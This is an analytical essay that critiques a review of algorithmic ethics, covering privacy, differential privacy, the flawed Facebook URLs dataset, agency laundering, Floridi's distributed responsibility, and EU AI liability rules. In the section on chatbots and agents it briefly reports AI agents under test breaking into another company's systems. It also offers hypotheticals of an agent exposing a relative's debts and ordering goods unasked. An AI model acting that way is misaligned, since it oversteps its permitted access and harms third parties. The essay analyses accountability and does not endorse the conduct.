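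In a single political conversation, a chatbot with no information about its user can apparently change the user's mind almost as well as one with personal data, so protecting that data would do little to prevent such persuasion. This may not hold for a shop or video service that has tracked someone for ten years, because it has far more information than a questionnaire provides and can keep trying different approaches until one works.

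### Giving people a say

The case for participatory design is that people who use a system, or live with its decisions, know things about their own lives that engineers don't. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop" extends participation to systems that affect a whole society. Different groups state what they value and negotiate a compromise, which Rahwan calls an algorithmic social contract. They then monitor whether the system follows the contract, and they can amend or reverse its decisions.

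Critics object that participation can be token. A company might consult residents about minor design details after it has already decided to install cameras. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use consultation to make a project look legitimate. Rahwan's framework may answer this objection, because participants can reverse decisions as well as discuss them, but this only helps if the operator is obliged to obey. The review does not explain who would enforce that obligation, or how millions of users with conflicting values would agree.

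The review also suggests letting users correct their own profiles, for example by adding categories that the system lacks. This would help someone whose profile is wrong, but a person may not want an insurer to have an accurate profile of them. Milano and colleagues also warn that such controls can leave users "only nominally empowered", because few people have the time or skill to manage them, and those who do get better protection. Taddeo and Floridi co-wrote both papers, but the review cites the Milano paper in favour of user input without repeating its warning. A less demanding option, which Milano and colleagues report from other researchers, is a choice of ready-made "recommendation personae". For example, a reader could pick a news recommender that favours variety without having to adjust many individual settings.

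Robert Sloan and Richard Warner's information coordination norms are shared rules about where information may go in a given setting. They leave individuals with less of the work of protecting their privacy. For example, a patient expects a doctor to use her medical history for a diagnosis, but would be alarmed if a recruiter had it. Tsamados and colleagues credit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with laying the basis for such norms.

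This is probably the review's best answer to the problem of opting out. A rule against recruiters using guesses about health would protect Dana even if the guess came entirely from other people's data. The rule could still allow the same guess in medical research, where Milano and colleagues think it might do good. But recruiters who broke the rule would be hard to catch, because an inference leaves less evidence than a stolen file.

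### Differential privacy

The most technical remedy in the review is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a system releases, usually by adding random noise. If 1,000 people viewed a web page, the published figure might be 1,004 or 997, so nobody can tell from it whether a particular person was among them.

To state the limit exactly, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and let M be the procedure that produces the release. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

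Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one person's data. A lower value means stronger privacy but less accurate results. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, typically between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million according to *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*.

ε is easier to judge by what a snoop could learn. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice shared a certain link. Ignoring δ, the release can raise his confidence to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table applies this formula to ε values that the privacy blogger Ted collected from companies' documents for *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

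| Release | What the value covers | ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook links data, one type of action | 99% of users | 0.41 | 60% |
| Facebook links data, all types of action | 96.6% of users | 1.69 | 84% |
| Apple emoji suggestions | One user's data for a day | 4 | 98% |
| Apple detection of unwanted autoplay | One user's data for a day | 16 | Over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less. Still, a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while promising very little protection, so people can't judge the claim without knowing the value of ε and what it covers.

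Differential privacy also does little to address the review's argument about groups. It guarantees that a result will be nearly the same whether or not Dana's data are included, but Dana's complaint was that the service could make the same guess about her without her data. A differentially private study could still publish the finding that 80% of people who watched those two films have young children, and anyone could then apply it to her. Tsamados and colleagues present the method as a balance between privacy and usefulness, but don't mention that it fails to provide the group privacy they have just called necessary.

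The same limit applies to LLMs. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers each training sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model should not be able to reveal it, but it may still learn a fact that appears in many. Google prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised the rest. However, the privacy protection made the model less useful. Google judged it about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Training with differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from inferring that someone who makes hook turns probably lives in Melbourne.

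### The Facebook dataset

Tsamados and colleagues' main example of differential privacy is a dataset about 38 million links. They say the method allowed Facebook and Social Science One to release the dataset safely. Social Science One is an organisation that arranges for academics to study company data. Its founders, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily, announced the release in February 2020. The dataset covers links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times since January 2017, and shows what kinds of users viewed, clicked on and shared them. Only approved researchers could use it.

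King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, describe differential privacy less favorably than the review does. They had expected the work on the dataset to take two months, but it took twenty. They thought that grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers and auditing their analyses would protect privacy well enough. Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, took a stricter view of the law. King and Persily accepted differential privacy to resolve the disagreement, and call it "a technological solution to a political problem".

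The noise made the data harder to use. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, a link's total shares can come out lower than its shares by people who never clicked on it, which is impossible in reality. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, explain that an analyst who ignores the noise can find an effect that is too small, too large or even in the wrong direction. They developed methods that correct for this but make the estimates more uncertain.

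In September 2021, seven months after the journal published the review, Facebook admitted that the dataset the review praises had left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of Facebook's users in the country. According to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes a newspaper report, the flawed version dated from the original release in February 2020, and data from other countries were unaffected. King said that dozens of papers had relied on the dataset. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their findings applied only to the half of US users whom Facebook had included.

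Differential privacy didn't cause this mistake, which Facebook would have made even if it had released the data without noise. Researchers can't correct for it with Evans and King's methods, because those deal with random errors, not with missing people.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) used the corrected data to redo their estimate of the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news in December 2018. The estimate fell from 10% to 7%, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. But a representative panel of users gave only 2.5%. Allen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the 100-share threshold, because people are more likely to publicly share fake news than other links they see. Unlike the omission of users, the threshold was partly a privacy measure. Ted notes that Facebook used a differentially private count to decide which links to discard.

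"Safely" is therefore a fair description of the release for at least most of Facebook's users, but a reader of the review could easily and wrongly take it to mean that the data were accurate. Researchers kept using the dataset after the correction. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), for example, used it to look for changes in news engagement around major updates to Facebook's feed.

### When software acts for the user

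A recommender system still leaves the final choice to the user, but a personal agent can remove that choice. Personal agents are LLM-based systems that take actions for a user, such as sending email or buying things through accounts the user connects.

People can delegate a task without losing autonomy, as they do when they hire an accountant to save time on their taxes. Delegation differs from steering because the user decides what she wants before the software gets involved. Someone who asks a software agent to find running shoes for under $100, for example, has already chosen the goal and the price limit. She may even avoid some steering, since she won't see the shop's countdown timers and "only two left" warnings.

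The difference shrinks if the agent looks at 400 pairs of shoes and she sees only the pair that arrives, because she can't tell whether it chose them for comfort or because the seller had a deal with the agent's developer. It shrinks further if the agent notices that her shoes are old and orders new ones without being asked, since it has then chosen the goal as well. The review's three sources of lost autonomy can be turned into questions about what an agent does: who set the goal, can she find out why the agent chose as it did, and can she undo it? She can return shoes but can't unsend an email, so it would be sensible for an agent to ask before sending one, whoever is legally liable for it.

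AI agents also raise the problem of consent again. If a user asks an agent to buy her brother a birthday present, it might read years of his messages in her inbox and infer his clothing size, his debts and the state of his marriage. She agreed to this when she connected her account, but her brother has not consented to the agent reading his messages or drawing these conclusions.

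## Who is responsible when an algorithm causes harm?

Suppose the agent that read the brother's messages then mentions his debts in an email to the whole family. An engineer might find the cause within an hour, perhaps an instruction to be thorough. The family would still have to work out whether the brother is owed an apology by his sister, who connected her account, or by the company that built the agent. Traceability covers both finding the cause and identifying who is responsible, and it is easy to think that finding the cause completes both tasks.

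In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish causal from moral responsibility using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain is causally responsible because his drinking helps to explain the wreck. To be morally responsible, he must also have had a duty to keep the ship safe and the capacity to carry it out, including access to the relevant facts. If he drank because of severe clinical anxiety, he may have caused the wreck without being to blame for it. Rubel and his co-authors add that a morally responsible person owes others an account of their reasons.

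### Why control and intention are hard to find

People usually blame someone for what that person controlled and meant to do. Machine learning weakens that control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some systems change their own rules while running, so nobody controls them well enough to be responsible for what they do. He called this the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

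Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but they point out that Matthias looks only at the moment when the toy hits the child. The manufacturer had complete control over its earlier decision to sell a heavy, unpredictable machine for use around toddlers, possibly without enough testing. Many apparent gaps probably disappear once someone asks about the choices made before the software started running.

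It is harder to tell what people intended when many of them contribute to a harm. Floridi (2016) argues in *Faultless responsibility* that if Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause *C*. In the invented hiring case, the data seller meant to sell records, the developer meant to predict who would stay in a job, and the employer meant to reduce staff turnover, but none of them meant to reject Black applicants.

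The data trade also makes it harder in practice to establish who is responsible. Tsamados and colleagues cite Matthew Crain (2018), who found that often nobody can trace data to its original source once it has entered the market. Sellers protect their methods as trade secrets, the companies that collect data are often not the ones that sell it, and brokers mix real records with computer-generated guesses that have no original source. A rejected applicant might therefore never learn who first recorded her address wrongly.

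Being unable to trace data to its source matters less for bias than for individual errors. Without tracing each bill to its source, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the disparity in the hospital software came from the choice of medical cost as its target. A missing source also doesn't excuse the employer, who chose to rely on data that nobody could check.

### Agency laundering

In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in "Jew hater" and similar topics. The journalists recount in Scientific American's *Facebook's Anti-Semitic Ad Categories Persisted after Promised Hate Speech Crackdown* that the categories contained almost 2,300 people, and that $30 bought three promoted posts aimed at them. Facebook's software also suggested other categories to enlarge the audience, including "Second Amendment".

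Facebook replied that algorithms had created the categories from what users entered in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, and still count the case as agency laundering. By their definition, an organisation launders its agency when all of the following hold:

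- It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
- It gives a piece of software, a committee or some other process a causal role there.
- It implies that the process has morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable.
- It thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the result.
- It therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

Facebook's reply correctly explained where the categories came from, but not why the company had built a system that sold access to almost any audience with so little human checking. Facebook also promised to fix the problem, and Rubel and his co-authors take that promise as evidence that the problem had been within the company's control.

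Tsamados and colleagues shorten the definition to distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm. This omits the last condition, which helps distinguish laundering from merely blaming an algorithm. For example, an employer who says "the software was faulty, and here is why we bought it and didn't test it" is blaming an algorithm but not laundering.

Public bodies do this too. From 2012, Houston's school district rated its teachers with secret commercial software, and over three years it got rid of between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. The district refused to correct a mistake in one teacher's score because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores. The teachers sued, and a court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process. Someone could have found the cause of a wrong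 score, but the district had chosen a system that made looking for it too expensive.

Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the 2016 Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS scores. The state's Supreme Court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to support any use of it with independent reasons. The judge therefore remains responsible for the sentence. The rule is a good one, but as Rubel and colleagues acknowledge, a judge who has already seen a high score may find reasons that agree with it.

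### Floridi's proposal

The authors of the 2016 map had named one gap in the research, responsibility shared across a network of people and software. Floridi was one of them, and he published his own answer in the same year. It concerns distributed moral responsibility, meaning responsibility for an outcome that a network of agents produces through acts that may each be morally neutral. Floridi proposes the following procedure:

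1. Identify the bad outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

An agent can override the default by showing that it had no part in the interactions that led to the harm.

The procedure is modelled on back-propagation, a method for training neural networks. Software measures the error in a network's output and works backwards, adjusting the connections that produced it. Floridi treats a society as such a network, in which laws, codes of conduct and incentives make the adjustments. The comparison fails in an important respect, because back-propagation changes each connection according to its effect on the error, whereas Floridi starts by making everyone equally and maximally responsible.

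That part comes from strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for damage even if they weren't careless and meant no harm. The operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, is liable for damage the plant causes. Floridi extends the idea to moral responsibility and applies it to each agent rather than to the group as a whole.

Floridi borrows the idea of common knowledge from logic, where everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can create this common knowledge. If all the agents know in advance that each will be held responsible for the result, they have a reason to restrain one another, which may prevent the harm.

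Two Dutch cases show how the default works and when it does not apply. Dutch traffic rules allow no more than two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948, the country's Supreme Court held all three members of a group fully responsible for riding three abreast, because any of them could easily have corrected this. In 1931, it had held only the fourth boat responsible for mooring beside three others where the limit was three, because moving the others would have been much harder.

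Tsamados and colleagues report that Floridi's approach separates responsibility from punishment and reward and aims to correct mistakes. This fairly describes its main purpose, but the separation isn't complete, since the cyclists in Floridi's example each face a fine and he expects shared rewards to encourage good outcomes.

The table applies his default to the hiring software, which marked down applicants who lived far away.

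| Party | Contribution | Possible correction | What might override the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | Sold records used to build the model | Document the records and restrict their use in hiring | The developer never used its records |
| Developer | Built a model that favours short commutes | Remove distance, retrain and test again | The employer added the distance rule itself |
| Employer | Set the cut-off and rejected people | Compare rejection rates and reconsider past applicants | Very little, since it made the decisions |

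After these changes, the three would check whether the gap in rejection rates had closed and, if it hadn't, start again.

When responsibility is shared this widely, there is a risk that nobody will feel responsible. Floridi worries that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", so he gives each party full responsibility instead of a third of it. But each of the three companies can still wait for the others to act. Unlike a cyclist, who can brake, the data seller can't fix the problem alone, because it can't retrain the developer's model. It would help to specify who must act first. The employer is the obvious choice, because it is the only one of the three that the applicant has dealt with.

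The opposite worry is that the scheme burdens people who controlled very little. Floridi concedes that some responsibility is tragic, meaning that it falls on people who could not have prevented the harm. Otherwise he relies on common knowledge, since people who know the rule beforehand can take care or stay out. He also allows responsibility to vary with a party's ability to avoid the harm, as it did for the boats.

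The reply works well for the developer and the employer, who can test a product or refuse a contract, but badly for a recruiter who would lose her job by refusing to use the software. Floridi admits that a successful executive can protest more easily than a young employee. Crain's finding is also a problem for the reply, because nobody can complete the second step, identifying the network, without knowing where the data came from. Floridi accepts that this step may sometimes be impossible.

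Even when Floridi's scheme works, careful companies might abandon useful projects while reckless ones continue. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, much as businesses insure themselves against liability, and would still hold reckless parties individually responsible. Because his proposal takes too little account of what each person could have done, it is more convincing as a rule about who must help repair a harm than as a rule about who deserves blame.

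### Overseers and public reasons

Someone has to hold the parties accountable, and one option is a separate oversight body. The 2021 review's example is the panel that scrutinised DeepMind Health, a unit of the AI company DeepMind. According to the review, the panel had "unfettered access" to the company until Google, DeepMind's owner, halted the panel in 2019.

DeepMind set up the panel in 2016, after concerns about how it handled patient data in a project with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (13 November 2018) that the team behind DeepMind's app for doctors and nurses would join Google. According to Research Professional News, the move also meant the end of the panel. The company explained that the panel focused too heavily on Britain to suit an international business, as reported in Silicon UK's *Google To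 Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

The claim of unfettered access is doubtful. Panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story. Even full access wouldn't have protected the panel from a reorganisation by the company it was overseeing. Tsamados and colleagues also cite a warning that no single ethics committee can realistically guarantee the quality and integrity of work with big data.

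The review takes a simpler remedy from Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2019), which is that an organisation should take responsibility for its algorithms however opaque they are. It should know what it is using, validate it and test it. This would remove the incentive to buy a system that nobody understands, since ignorance would no longer be an excuse. The remedy does not specify what the organisation must tell someone who objects to a decision.

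In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines an organisation as accountable to a person if it must justify its conduct to her and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. This definition leaves open whose standards decide what is adequate. If the organisation's standards decide, accountability becomes a formality, but if the individual's do, one person with unusual beliefs could veto a careful and accurate system.

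Binns's answer is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. A bank can't defend a refused loan by appealing to divine providence. Complaints must meet the same standard, so a tenant who used to benefit from landlords' religious favouritism can't object when new software removes that advantage. If a company can say only that a neural network produced the decision, Binns thinks we may conclude that it has failed by default to justify it.

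The employer in the hiring example could say that people who live nearby stay longer. That is a public kind of reason, but the employer would also have to answer the objection that nearby housing is mostly white and that long commutes don't stop people from doing good work. Binns narrows the argument usefully, but he deliberately leaves open which principles everyone shares, and his scheme still needs somebody with the power to impose the sanction.

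### Bluewashing and dumping

Companies can also appear to welcome questions without answering them. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defines "ethics bluewashing" as making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. It is the digital counterpart of greenwashing, and one form is an advisory group with no power. The DeepMind panel is a mixed case, because its members doubted their power but were evidently willing to criticise.

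"Ethics dumping" means doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results. Floridi's example is a company that trains facial recognition on people's data in a country with weak privacy law, then uses the finished product in the EU. An investigator who examined only the European product might find nothing wrong with it. Floridi recommends certifying products to address both practices. For dumping, this would include checking where and how a company developed them. Certification could also help with untraceable data, provided the certifier doesn't depend on the company for its existence.

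### Chatbots and agents

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline later refused to refund the difference because the policy elsewhere on its site did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia summarised one of Air Canada's arguments as the claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

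The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada hadn't said what kind of software the chatbot used, so the case may not have involved an LLM. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that people can sometimes settle who is responsible without solving the causal problem.

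It also exposes an oddity in Floridi's proposal. His networks can include software, so a sufficiently adaptive AI agent could count as responsible, in the sense that someone should correct it. Under Floridi's default, Air Canada would still be fully responsible alongside its chatbot. But in everyday speech, calling software responsible suggests that its owner is less so. Rubel and colleagues avoid the problem by tying responsibility to relationships in which people can reasonably resent each other and demand reasons.

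AI agents raise the problem of control again, because they choose many of their own steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI may not have been able to predict each step, which is Matthias's point, but a developer can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing its details. Fewer parties were involved than in the hiring example, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that people and AI should control systems like these as a team, because a human supervisor easily loses track of what an automated system is doing.

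### Logs and liability in the EU

The EU's AI Act deals with the causal problem through record-keeping. High-risk systems, which include hiring software, must automatically log events while they run. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rules were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for hiring software and most other listed uses, but after a European Commission proposal in November 2025 the EU moved to postpone that date to 2 December 2027.

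A log could show that the hiring software scored an applicant at 41, that the cut-off was 50 and that a recruiter rejected her two minutes later. For an LLM agent, it could show the instructions the agent received and the actions it took, but not necessarily why it took them. Many everyday agents also fall outside the high-risk list. Six months is a short time for someone who doesn't yet suspect that software rejected her.

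Liability rules determine who must pay for harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim that the directive would make easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

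The revised Product Liability Directive is still due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. This is close to Floridi's default, except that it assigns financial liability rather than moral responsibility.

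The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The rejected applicant would therefore have to rely on discrimination law, and a European in Moffatt's position would need contract or consumer law. Where the directive applies, victims can get compensation even if nobody finds the exact cause, but the company can pay without explaining what happened.

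The AI Act's separate right to an explanation comes closer to addressing the moral problem. If a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This makes it harder for an employer to blame its software, but it does not oblige the employer to give reasons that the applicant could reasonably accept, as Binns would ask.
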